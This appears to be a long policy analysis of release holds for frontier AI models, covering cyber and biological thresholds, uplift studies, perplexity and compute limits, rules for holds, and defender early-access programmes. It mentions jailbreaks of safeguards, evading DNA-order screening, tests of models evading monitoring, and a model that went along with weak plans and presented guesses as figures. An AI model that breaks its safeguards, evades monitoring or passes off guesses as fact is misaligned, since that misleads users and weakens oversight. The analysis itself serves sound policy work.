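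The tasks are hard to keep secret during the test itself. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the tasks normally pass through those servers, where the developer could save them. If the government runs the model on its own machines instead, it needs a copy of the weights, which adds to the risk that the weights are stolen.

Developers also can no longer predict whether a model will exceed the threshold, so they can't plan a launch date or decide beforehand how much to spend on safeguards. The order reduces this problem by letting them ask about a model while they are still building it.

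Mistakes in a classified benchmark are also harder to find, because far fewer people could notice them. OpenAI found that the public scoring program for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, sometimes misjudged which flaw a model had exploited, and reported an improvement to the maintainer. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym had descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw. A classified benchmark could contain similar errors.

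The government could keep the current tasks secret but publish the token budget, the scoring rules, a set of retired tasks and a plain description of the threshold. Developers could then test their models on the retired tasks to get a rough idea of how close their models are to the threshold.

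## Why biological capability needs a different schedule

A hold on a model that can hack gives defenders time to patch their software. Software companies can write a patch in days, and organisations take a median of 43 days to finish installing one. Preparing for a new disease takes much longer. The COVID-19 vaccines were the fastest in history. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, British and American regulators authorised their first vaccines that December, and manufacturers then needed many more months to supply the world. In normal times, a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The other biological defences that Toner lists, such as stockpiles, disease monitoring and the screening of DNA orders, also have to be ready before an attack.

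A 30-day hold therefore does little against biological misuse. In the delay model, patching halves the exposure every 60 days, so a 30-day hold removes 29% of it. If biological defences halved the exposure every two years, the same hold would remove about 3%, because attackers would start a month later but face almost the same defences. The formula would give a hold of four years instead of 120 days, and no developer keeps its lead for that long.

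Withdrawing a model also does less to limit biological harm than cyber harm. If criminals use a hosted model to attack companies, the developer can cut off their access and prevent further attacks. A pathogen that spreads between people keeps doing harm after its maker has lost access to the model, so one success could account for most of the damage.

A regulator also cannot learn much by releasing a model to a few people and watching for misuse. Suppose biological attacks happen once in ten years on average, and a model doubles that rate. The chance of no attack in the first 90 days falls only from about 98% to 95%, so three months without one would be almost no evidence that the model was safe. A regulator has more reason to wait for evidence that the model gives little uplift, or that its safeguards work, than to wait for a set date.

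### What written tests measure

The most widely quoted evidence on uplift comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), 279 questions about practical laboratory problems in virology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%. That model, OpenAI's o3, beat 94% of the experts (METR, 2026).

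The experts' score is low partly because of how the questions are marked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. An expert who judged each of five statements correctly 74% of the time would get only about 22% of such questions right (0.74⁵). A model that scored 58% on such questions would be judging about 90% of the statements correctly. The model is still clearly better, but the difference in knowledge is smaller than the scores suggest.

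Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, compared with 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Claude Opus 5. On an older version of Anthropic's test software, Opus 5 had scored 59% and Mythos 5 56%, so a software update reversed their order. A regulator can't base a threshold on differences this small. A threshold at the experts' level wouldn't help tell new models apart either, because leading models passed it in 2025.

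Developers don't always use the same questions either. Reflection left out the 172 questions that need images when it tested its Beam model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), so its result can't be compared directly with a score on the full test.

Other tests give AI agents computer work that could be used in an experiment. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments and evading the screening of DNA orders. Every agent tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. In three laboratory checks, a robot running code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

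That shows some of the computer work carries over to a laboratory, but not that a model can manage a whole project. Anthropic plans to stop reporting a similar test of screening evasion because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work biologically. The test's automatic grading may pass designs that would fail and reject some that would work.

### Novices with and without AI

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models help people who lack the relevant training. On eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer, they compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. Ten participants had backgrounds such as English or philosophy, and 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

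The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also scored higher than the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. But models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a more skilled user might have gained more. The study was small, participants knew which group they were in, and nobody had to carry out an experiment.

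Novices gained far less in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The others had only the internet.

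Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, even though these rates alone suggest no uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have a 64% chance of missing a true doubling of the odds of success.

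Other results suggest that AI helped modestly. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably didn't triple a novice's chance of success on such a task.

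That does not establish a limit for the models of late 2026. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had free use of a laboratory and materials and did the tasks separately. It was harder in others, because they had no teacher or colleagues and could work only in four-hour sessions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows hand skills better than text does.

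How much weight the laboratory result deserves depends on whether hands-on skill is the main obstacle. Chan and colleagues conclude that it remains a substantial one, but they also cite an analysis arguing that people overstate it. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, better written advice will help novices only a little until models can coach them by video or direct laboratory robots. If it isn't, the gains on computer-based tasks are an early warning of similar gains in the laboratory.

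### Help for trained biologists

Novices may be the wrong people to study, because a trained biologist already has the hands-on laboratory skills and good advice could remove the main remaining obstacle. Published laboratory trials have concentrated on novices, and the evidence on experts comes mostly from written exercises. In one written exercise, Anthropic found that PhD-level biologists with Mythos Preview scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

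Anthropic defines its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons as follows:

- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2:** the model can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

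The company treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 and concluded, with some uncertainty, that it had not reached CB-2. In the company's tests, biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means that its insights are comparable to a world-leading expert's. None of the experts has given any model a 4.

Another exercise suggests the decision is closer. Five teams, which paired PhD-level biologists with people skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. Independent graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. On this task, the model largely made up for missing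 specialist knowledge, which is close to what CB-2 describes.

Anthropic's case for staying below CB-2 is based on the model's weaknesses in longer, less defined work. The model rarely produced new ideas and tended to go along with a user's weak plan. It also gave figures that turned out to be guesses, and often only experts caught the errors. These are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a leading specialist throughout a long project, which a 16-hour exercise on paper can't test. But five teams and one task are weak evidence for either conclusion, and Anthropic, which sells the model, made the judgement.

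### Safeguards as the condition for release

Developers began adding biological safeguards before they had proof of dangerous uplift. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights. It did so because it couldn't rule out the level of uplift that ASL-3 addresses, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). Part of its evidence came from a planning trial described in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

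OpenAI took a similar course. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 the company expected some successors to o3 to reach its "High" level for biology and was increasing its safety testing to prepare. The next month it applied the High classification to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to Tokenfeed, even GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built for speed, has since received the same rating.

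Both companies released their models at these levels, but with extra protections. The safeguards also affected when Fable 5 was released. Anthropic spent months improving them and launched the model in June 2026, when it judged them "robust enough for a general release". Anthropic has acknowledged that Fable 5's biological abilities could give a malicious actor significant uplift, so a serious failure of the safeguards would matter.

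Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards in September. They restrict dual-use research as well as plainly harmful requests, even though the company judged the underlying model to be below CB-2. Vetted researchers can use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions through a Life Sciences Verification Program. The restrictions have no expiry date. Access grows when Anthropic verifies more researchers or when its classifiers get better at distinguishing medical work from an attack.

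This is a better starting point for a regulator than a fixed hold, but it works only until an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove, can provide the same help. Vaccine makers and DNA companies therefore have to start preparing when a hosted model first shows the capability, rather than wait for an open-weight model to match it.

### Biological design tools

Many biological design tools are already openly available. These are AI models trained on proteins or genetic sequences, which scientists use to predict how a molecule will behave or to design a new one. Chan and colleagues describe a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Its researchers examined 57 of the most advanced and found that 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people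 could get it.

These tools can do a great deal of good. Researchers have used them to design working proteins for medicine. They have also used the Evo models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those viruses worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues knew of no published study showing that a new human pathogen designed by AI worked. Designing one would be much harder than designing a single working protein, because the pathogen would need several traits at once, including the ability to spread and to escape the immune system.

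Chatbot safeguards, such as refusing requests, don't transfer well to these tools, which take in and return sequences. A sequence reveals much less about the user's purpose than a request in plain language does. Evo 2's developers instead left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later trained the model on such viruses, which gave it a modest ability in the area its developers had tried to exclude. Leaving out data still makes misuse harder, but the developer has to do it before training, long before a regulator would start a release window.

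The division between chatbots and design tools is also becoming less clear. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, a general-purpose model, has designed new binding proteins on its own, which laboratory experiments validated. Binding to a target is an early step in making a drug, and this result is weak evidence about whether a model could design something dangerous. But a regulator that tests a general-purpose model only by asking it questions would now miss part of what it can do, especially when the model can use open design tools.

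### A screening flaw fixed before publication

In 2023 a Microsoft-led team found that open protein-design tools could also weaken an existing defence, the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to compare customers' orders with known dangerous sequences. The tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often missed them, even though some of the new versions might still work. The team tested this only on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

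The design tools were already public, so Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues could only delay revealing the weakness in screening software to attackers. They worked privately with DNA-synthesis companies and the makers of screening software, who improved their products before the team published its results in *Science* in October 2025. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to keep their harmful function. The team also withheld its most sensitive data and code from the paper and arranged for an independent biosecurity organisation to vet researchers who asked for them.

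The project took two years from start to publication, about eight times the 90 days that the software industry normally allows. It was also an unusually easy case, because a small number of companies could install the fix. No comparable group could update the world's vaccines or hospitals. The fix also did nothing about suppliers that don't screen orders.

### The H5N1 dispute

Scientists had argued about delaying the release of dangerous biological knowledge long before they had frontier AI models. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended publishing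 the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

Supporters of full publication argued that other scientists needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and to prepare vaccines. Opponents feared that someone would recreate the viruses or release them by accident. The proposed compromise was to give the full papers only to scientists with a good reason to see them, but nobody had a working system for choosing those scientists or sharing the papers with them.

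In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year because governments and scientists needed that long to agree on safety rules. The advisory board reviewed revised papers in March and reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to six for Fouchier's. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing, a kind of control that the Commerce Department later used on Anthropic's models. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

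The 60-day limit failed because it had no connection to how long the work would take. The search for a compromise failed because a journal could only publish the details or leave them out, and could not take them back once published. That constraint need not apply to AI, since the developer of a hosted model can offer everyone answers to most biology questions and limit the most dangerous help to people it has vetted. It does apply to an open-weight release, which the developer can neither limit to vetted users nor take back.

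### A threshold for cyber alone

Executive Order 14409 sets no threshold for biology, and its provision on trusted partners mentions the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure but not vaccines, DNA synthesis or disease monitoring. Brianna Rosen of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, argued that the government should also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities when deciding which models to cover. Otherwise, she warned, it could miss other sources of risk.

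Amodei wants mandatory independent testing for biological weapons risk in models above a set amount of computing power, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any model that fails. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described his proposals as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. A smaller change would be to add a biological threshold to the existing order and keep its 30 days of early access. Testers could use that time to try to break the model's safeguards. If the safeguards failed on day 29, the developer would need to repair them and have them retested before release, even if that took longer than the 30 days.

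## Matching the length of a hold to the level of capability

A 30-day hold and a hold that lasts until the safeguards pass can give the same model very different release dates. To compare these rules, a regulator needs to know what triggers each one, when its clock runs, what happens if officials miss a deadline, who has to prove what, and how a developer could game it. The GPT-5.6 hold left several of these points open. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that nobody had defined when the hold's clock started, what would justify an extension, or what would happen at the end.

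### What happens when time runs out

Other fields settled these points long ago, in different ways. Under US merger law, companies planning a large deal must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials do nothing in that time, the companies may go ahead. By contrast, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, even if the agency is late.

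| Review | Clock | When the clock runs out |
|---|---|---|
| US merger review | 30 days for most deals, longer if officials request more information | The companies may complete the deal |
| US foreign-investment review | 45 days, plus up to 45 for an investigation (60 in rare cases) and 15 for the president | Without clearance, the companies risk an order to undo the deal |
| FDA review of a first trial in people | 30 days | The trial may begin |
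| FDA review of a new drug for sale | A target of ten months, or six for priority drugs, usually after a 60-day initial check | The company keeps waiting |
| CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of software flaws | 45 days | CERT/CC publishes the flaw, patched or not |
| Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws | 90 days to patch, then 30 more before publishing details if the vendor meets the deadline | Google publishes the flaw |

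The FDA uses both defaults. A first trial may proceed unless the agency objects, because it exposes few volunteers and doctors can stop it. A company can't sell a drug until the agency approves it, because a drug on sale reaches far more people. The two disclosure deadlines put pressure on the vendor because it can't gain time by being slow.

The default matters most when a regulator is short of staff. Suppose an agency can review 10 models a year and developers submit 15. Under "proceed unless stopped", five models a year are released without review. Under "wait until approved", none are, but after two years 10 models are waiting and a newly submitted model would wait about a year, by which time an open-weight model would probably have matched its capabilities.

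In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, compared a possible rule for AI with the FDA's drug reviews. Castro rejects the comparison because he thinks models are more like software or publishing than drugs. He also points out that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. A review that slow would be useless for AI, but a regulator can require approval and still set itself a short deadline.

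De Mooy wants holds to have a maximum length, after which the model would be released by default. Officials who wanted to hold a model for longer would have to name the law that allowed it and give their reasons. They could reach only five decisions: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a further fixed delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. The developer would get a written explanation and could appeal to another authority.

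Release by default suits a hosted model, because the developer can still withdraw access if officials find a problem late. With open weights, if the agency misses one deadline, the model could be released permanently without review. "Wait until approved" is safer for open weights, as long as the agency has a legal duty to answer by a certain date.

### Five rules compared

The table gives a typical version of each rule. A legislator could change most of the details, especially the default.

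| Rule | Trigger | Clock | If the regulator is late | Burden of proof | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | A score above the threshold | The same number of days for every covered model | The developer may release | The regulator must justify a longer hold | Submit an unfinished version to start the clock early |
| Longer periods at higher levels | The level the model reaches | A set number of days for each level | The developer may release | The regulator must show that the model belongs in a higher level | Score just below the next level |
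| Stated conditions | A score above the threshold | No fixed end; the hold lasts until the model passes | The hold continues | The developer must show that it meets the conditions | Train the safeguards on the known tests |
| Equivalent models elsewhere | A score above every available model | Until another model matches it | The hold continues, up to a maximum | The developer must show that an equivalent exists | Release a slightly weaker model and cite it as the equivalent |
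| Staged widening | Each request to widen access | A minimum time at each step, then a check | Access stays at the current step | The developer must justify wider access | Call a mass launch a "preview" |

A fixed period is the easiest rule to plan around, but it is crude because a model just over the threshold waits as long as one far above it. Its effect depends on what the developer has to stop doing. Amodei has proposed a fixed wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve its future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version that Anthropic is trying would postpone it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. But Anthropic's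 six-week delay to its next training run would postpone it by only two or three days, partly because other research continues. These are medians from a speculative forecast, but they suggest that delaying a training run for six weeks can have less effect than a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones.

Longer holds at higher capability levels fit the delay model, where each doubling of the potential harm adds 60 days to the best hold until a rival catches up. But the boundaries between levels give a developer a strong reason to make its model underperform or to argue about the test. If a score of 79 means a 30-day hold and a score of 80 means 90 days, one extra point means 60 fewer days of sales. Adding two days per point instead would remove the jump, but then every small scoring error would change the release date.

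Conditions tie the hold to the problem that caused it. For a hosted model with dangerous cyber abilities, a regulator could require that:

- outside testers spend a set number of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak
- the company detects a staged attack and blocks it within, say, 48 hours
- auditors find no serious weakness in how the company protects the weights
- early partners have patched a stated share of the serious flaws they found with the model

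For a model with dangerous biological abilities, patching would drop off the list, and the safeguard tests would use biological requests.

Even many hours of testing under the first condition can't show that nobody will break the safeguards, so the regulator also needs the second condition. Suppose testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. If attempts succeed at random, the true rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, members of the public with the same skill would find about 300 in 100,000 hours.

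A condition that no developer can meet, such as complete resistance to jailbreaks, amounts to a ban. A vague condition lets officials keep asking for more, as they could in June, when nobody published the standard that Anthropic's models had to meet. Clear conditions also need a deadline for retesting, say ten days, or an agency could prolong a hold by not running the test. Even then, some decisions will require judgement. Lifland supports a government power to block releases but considers contested decisions unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature.

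The release of an equivalent model by another developer works better as a reason to end another kind of hold early than as the only rule. A hold does little once attackers can get the capability elsewhere. But if this were the only rule, a company would have to keep its model back until the hold had become useless, even if its safeguards were ready months earlier. A foreign laboratory could also set the release date. And if two American companies had equally strong models on hold, each could be waiting for the other to release first, so holds would need a maximum length.

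Widening access in stages produces evidence that testing can't, but only if the stages are large enough. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to someone who would attempt serious misuse. A stage with 1,000 accounts has only about a 10% chance of including such a person, and probably less if the users are vetted. A stage with 100,000 ordinary accounts would almost certainly include one. A month without misuse among a few partners is therefore weak evidence of what the public will do.

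### What could define the levels

Testing a model's skill at hacking and biology is the most direct way to set its capability level, but the tests are slow and expensive, and a developer can't run the full set until the model exists. A cheaper measure could be used to decide which models need these tests.

The usual threshold is based on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, which a developer can estimate before training begins. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and several American laws and bills set it at 10²⁶. De Mooy compares such a threshold with the published limits on encryption strength in export rules, which let companies know how the rules applied to them while the government kept its own assessment methods secret. She would use it only to decide which models to examine, because developers can structure training to stay below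 it, and later training can add abilities with little compute.

Anthropic has since shown that a compute threshold can miss models that advance the frontier. On 4 December, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the count includes training after the initial stage. A reply there points out that the largest models, such as Mythos, could still exceed the threshold. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most rivals'.

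A general index measures the finished model instead. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one score, much as CAISI's scale does. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a likely range of 151.5 to 158.4. That range covers about five months of progress on Epoch AI's trend of 16.6 points a year, cited in Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A general score can also hide a model's strengths or weaknesses in specific areas. Kimi K3, for example, ranked near the frontier overall but far below it in hacking.

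### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a third measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use it to compare models and set shared safety standards. Eight days later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written with its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal would hold back both the building and the release of stronger models until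 stated conditions are met.

To measure perplexity, a tester shows a model some text one token at a time and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formulas are:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the next four tokens are "The patch worked today", and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The loss is 0.80 and the perplexity is 2.24, so the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 2.24 equally likely tokens. A better model might give them probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, for a loss of 0.56 and a perplexity of 1.74. Because better models have lower losses, a limit would set how low a model's loss may go.

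GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of around 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.69 to 2.14, and the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. This small improvement in prediction accompanied a very large increase in ability, so someone choosing a loss limit in advance would struggle to know what a model at that limit could do.

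Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calling loss an excellent research tool but finding three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Among them, loss covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

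*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Holding models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

The measure is also easy to game. Kaplan argues that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite.

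Kaplan also objects that if a rule restricted only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to recent incidents. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), the company also points out that developers could use the wait to find better training methods.

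Ivanov estimated how quickly models would still improve under a limit on perplexity. Across 19 open-weight models, scores on the Epoch index rose by 13.3 points a year, and by 6.9 points, about half as much, after he adjusted for perplexity. If closed models behave the same way, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Progress might slow by less if reinforcement learning became companies' only route to stronger models.

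Scores from different companies can't be compared yet either, because each company tests on its own private data. An outside tester with access to the pretrained models could test them all on the same unseen text. In Ivanov's sample, it made little difference whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture.

A developer knows a model's perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, so a release regulator could still use a sharp fall as a signal to book testers. But perplexity can't be used to set the capability level, because it doesn't distinguish skill at hacking from skill at biology. Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with auditors inside each company to check the numbers. The monitoring tests and the research measure address loss of control more than misuse,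 so a rule for dual-use models would also need hacking and biology tests.

### One model, three dates

Suppose a developer submits a finished hosted model on 1 March and gives it to software defenders the same day. Tests put it above the cyber threshold and below the biological one. On 21 March, testers find a universal jailbreak. The developer needs 25 days to repair the safeguards, and the retest takes ten more. A rival publishes an open-weight model with the same cyber ability on 1 August.

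| Rule | Release date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 30 days | 31 March | The clock runs out, although the safeguards are still broken |
| Stated conditions | 25 April | The repaired safeguards pass the retest |
| Equivalent models elsewhere | 1 August | The rival's model becomes available |

Under the delay model's main assumptions, and with repairs that cut the potential harm by three-quarters, the total losses would be 275, 145 and 212 units, in the order of the table. The conditions rule has the lowest loss because the repairs are assumed to work. If they achieved nothing, the conditions rule's total would rise to 238 units, and waiting for the rival would be better.

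The biological result adds no time under any of these rules. If the model had exceeded the biological threshold too, the fixed rule would still give 31 March. But the conditions rule would also require the biological safeguards to pass, and the equivalence rule would hold the model back until a rival matched it in biology as well.

The developer might not need to hold the whole product. It could launch on 1 March and route cyber requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But that works only if users can't bypass the classifiers, and in this example the jailbreak of 21 March would have given the public access to the model's full cyber ability.

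### Updates and later fine-tuning

A model can become more capable after it has passed its review. Faisal reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. If a company delivered gains like these as updates to a product already on sale, a rule triggered only by new releases would not cover them.

A regulator could instead require a new test when a score rises by a certain amount. It should compare each update with the last version it tested. Suppose each monthly update adds two points and the trigger is a rise of five points. Comparing each version with the one before would never set off the trigger, however strong the model became, but comparing it with the last tested version would set it off in the third month. The regulator would also need a trigger for weaker safeguards, since narrowing what a classifier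 blocks can give users more help with dangerous tasks without changing the model.

New tools can have the same effect as new training. De Mooy warns that important abilities increasingly come from groups of AI agents that share information and use outside services, and that testing a single model would miss these abilities. A developer that lets customers run 64 agents together, for example, should test the product that way before launch.

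Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own data. The developer can test those versions and remove any that cross a threshold. Nobody can do that for every copy of an open-weight model, so the test has to come before release. The regulator could give a skilled team a realistic budget to fine-tune the model for hacking or biology, then base the model's capability level on the strongest version the team produces.

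## Giving defenders access first

Delaying a model's release gives defenders a head start only if they have the model while attackers don't. To set up early access, someone has to choose the partners, then check the organisations and the staff who will use the model. The partners scan code with it, and security experts confirm which of the flaws are real and report them to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then write patches, and users install them.

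The time this takes depends heavily on who owns the code. A bank that finds a flaw in its own payment system can do most of the work in-house. If the flaw is in a free software library that thousands of companies use, the fix may depend on one volunteer working in their spare time.

### Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing largely by how much damage an attack on their software could do. The programme began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 organisations. On 2 June the company announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare that were mostly absent from the first group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got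 the model. Anthropic also committed usage credits for the partners and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, according to a report carried by longform.social.

In August Anthropic found a way to reach more defenders without giving them direct access to Mythos 5. Business customers can have the model scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, according to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). A person must approve every patch. Customers can't prompt the model themselves, so they can't ask it for an exploit.

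Defenders can apply to join OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April the company released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less security work from vetted users, and that it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams after verifying them. OpenAI names US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler among the members. At the end of April, OpenAI promised to extend the programme to federal, state and local government, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*.

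An organisation that applies for access has to identify itself, name a contact and explain its intended use. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* forbids members to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems destructively or without permission. It also offers $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

SecurityBrief US reports that OpenAI doesn't think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Its approach can reach small teams that a selection committee wouldn't know about. But an identity check can't show what someone will do, so OpenAI depends more on monitoring. Anthropic's approach gives the model to those whose fixes protect the most people, though it covers few organisations. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers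 will need such tools.

### Where the queue forms

Anthropic itself also scans open-source software and publishes what happens to the results. The table gives the figures Anthropic (2026) reported on 2 November. These figures exclude the flaws that partners found in their own code.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
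| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. Six outside firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report. They have reviewed about one finding in six, so Anthropic has sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without that check.

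Patching now appears to be a tighter limit than review. Maintainers have patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. In early September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 26,153 findings, about 2,300 reports and 421 patches. Over the next eight weeks, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and sent about 2,800 reports, while maintainers released 208 patches. That is about 13 new reports for every new patch, so faster review would mostly move the queue from reviewers to maintainers.

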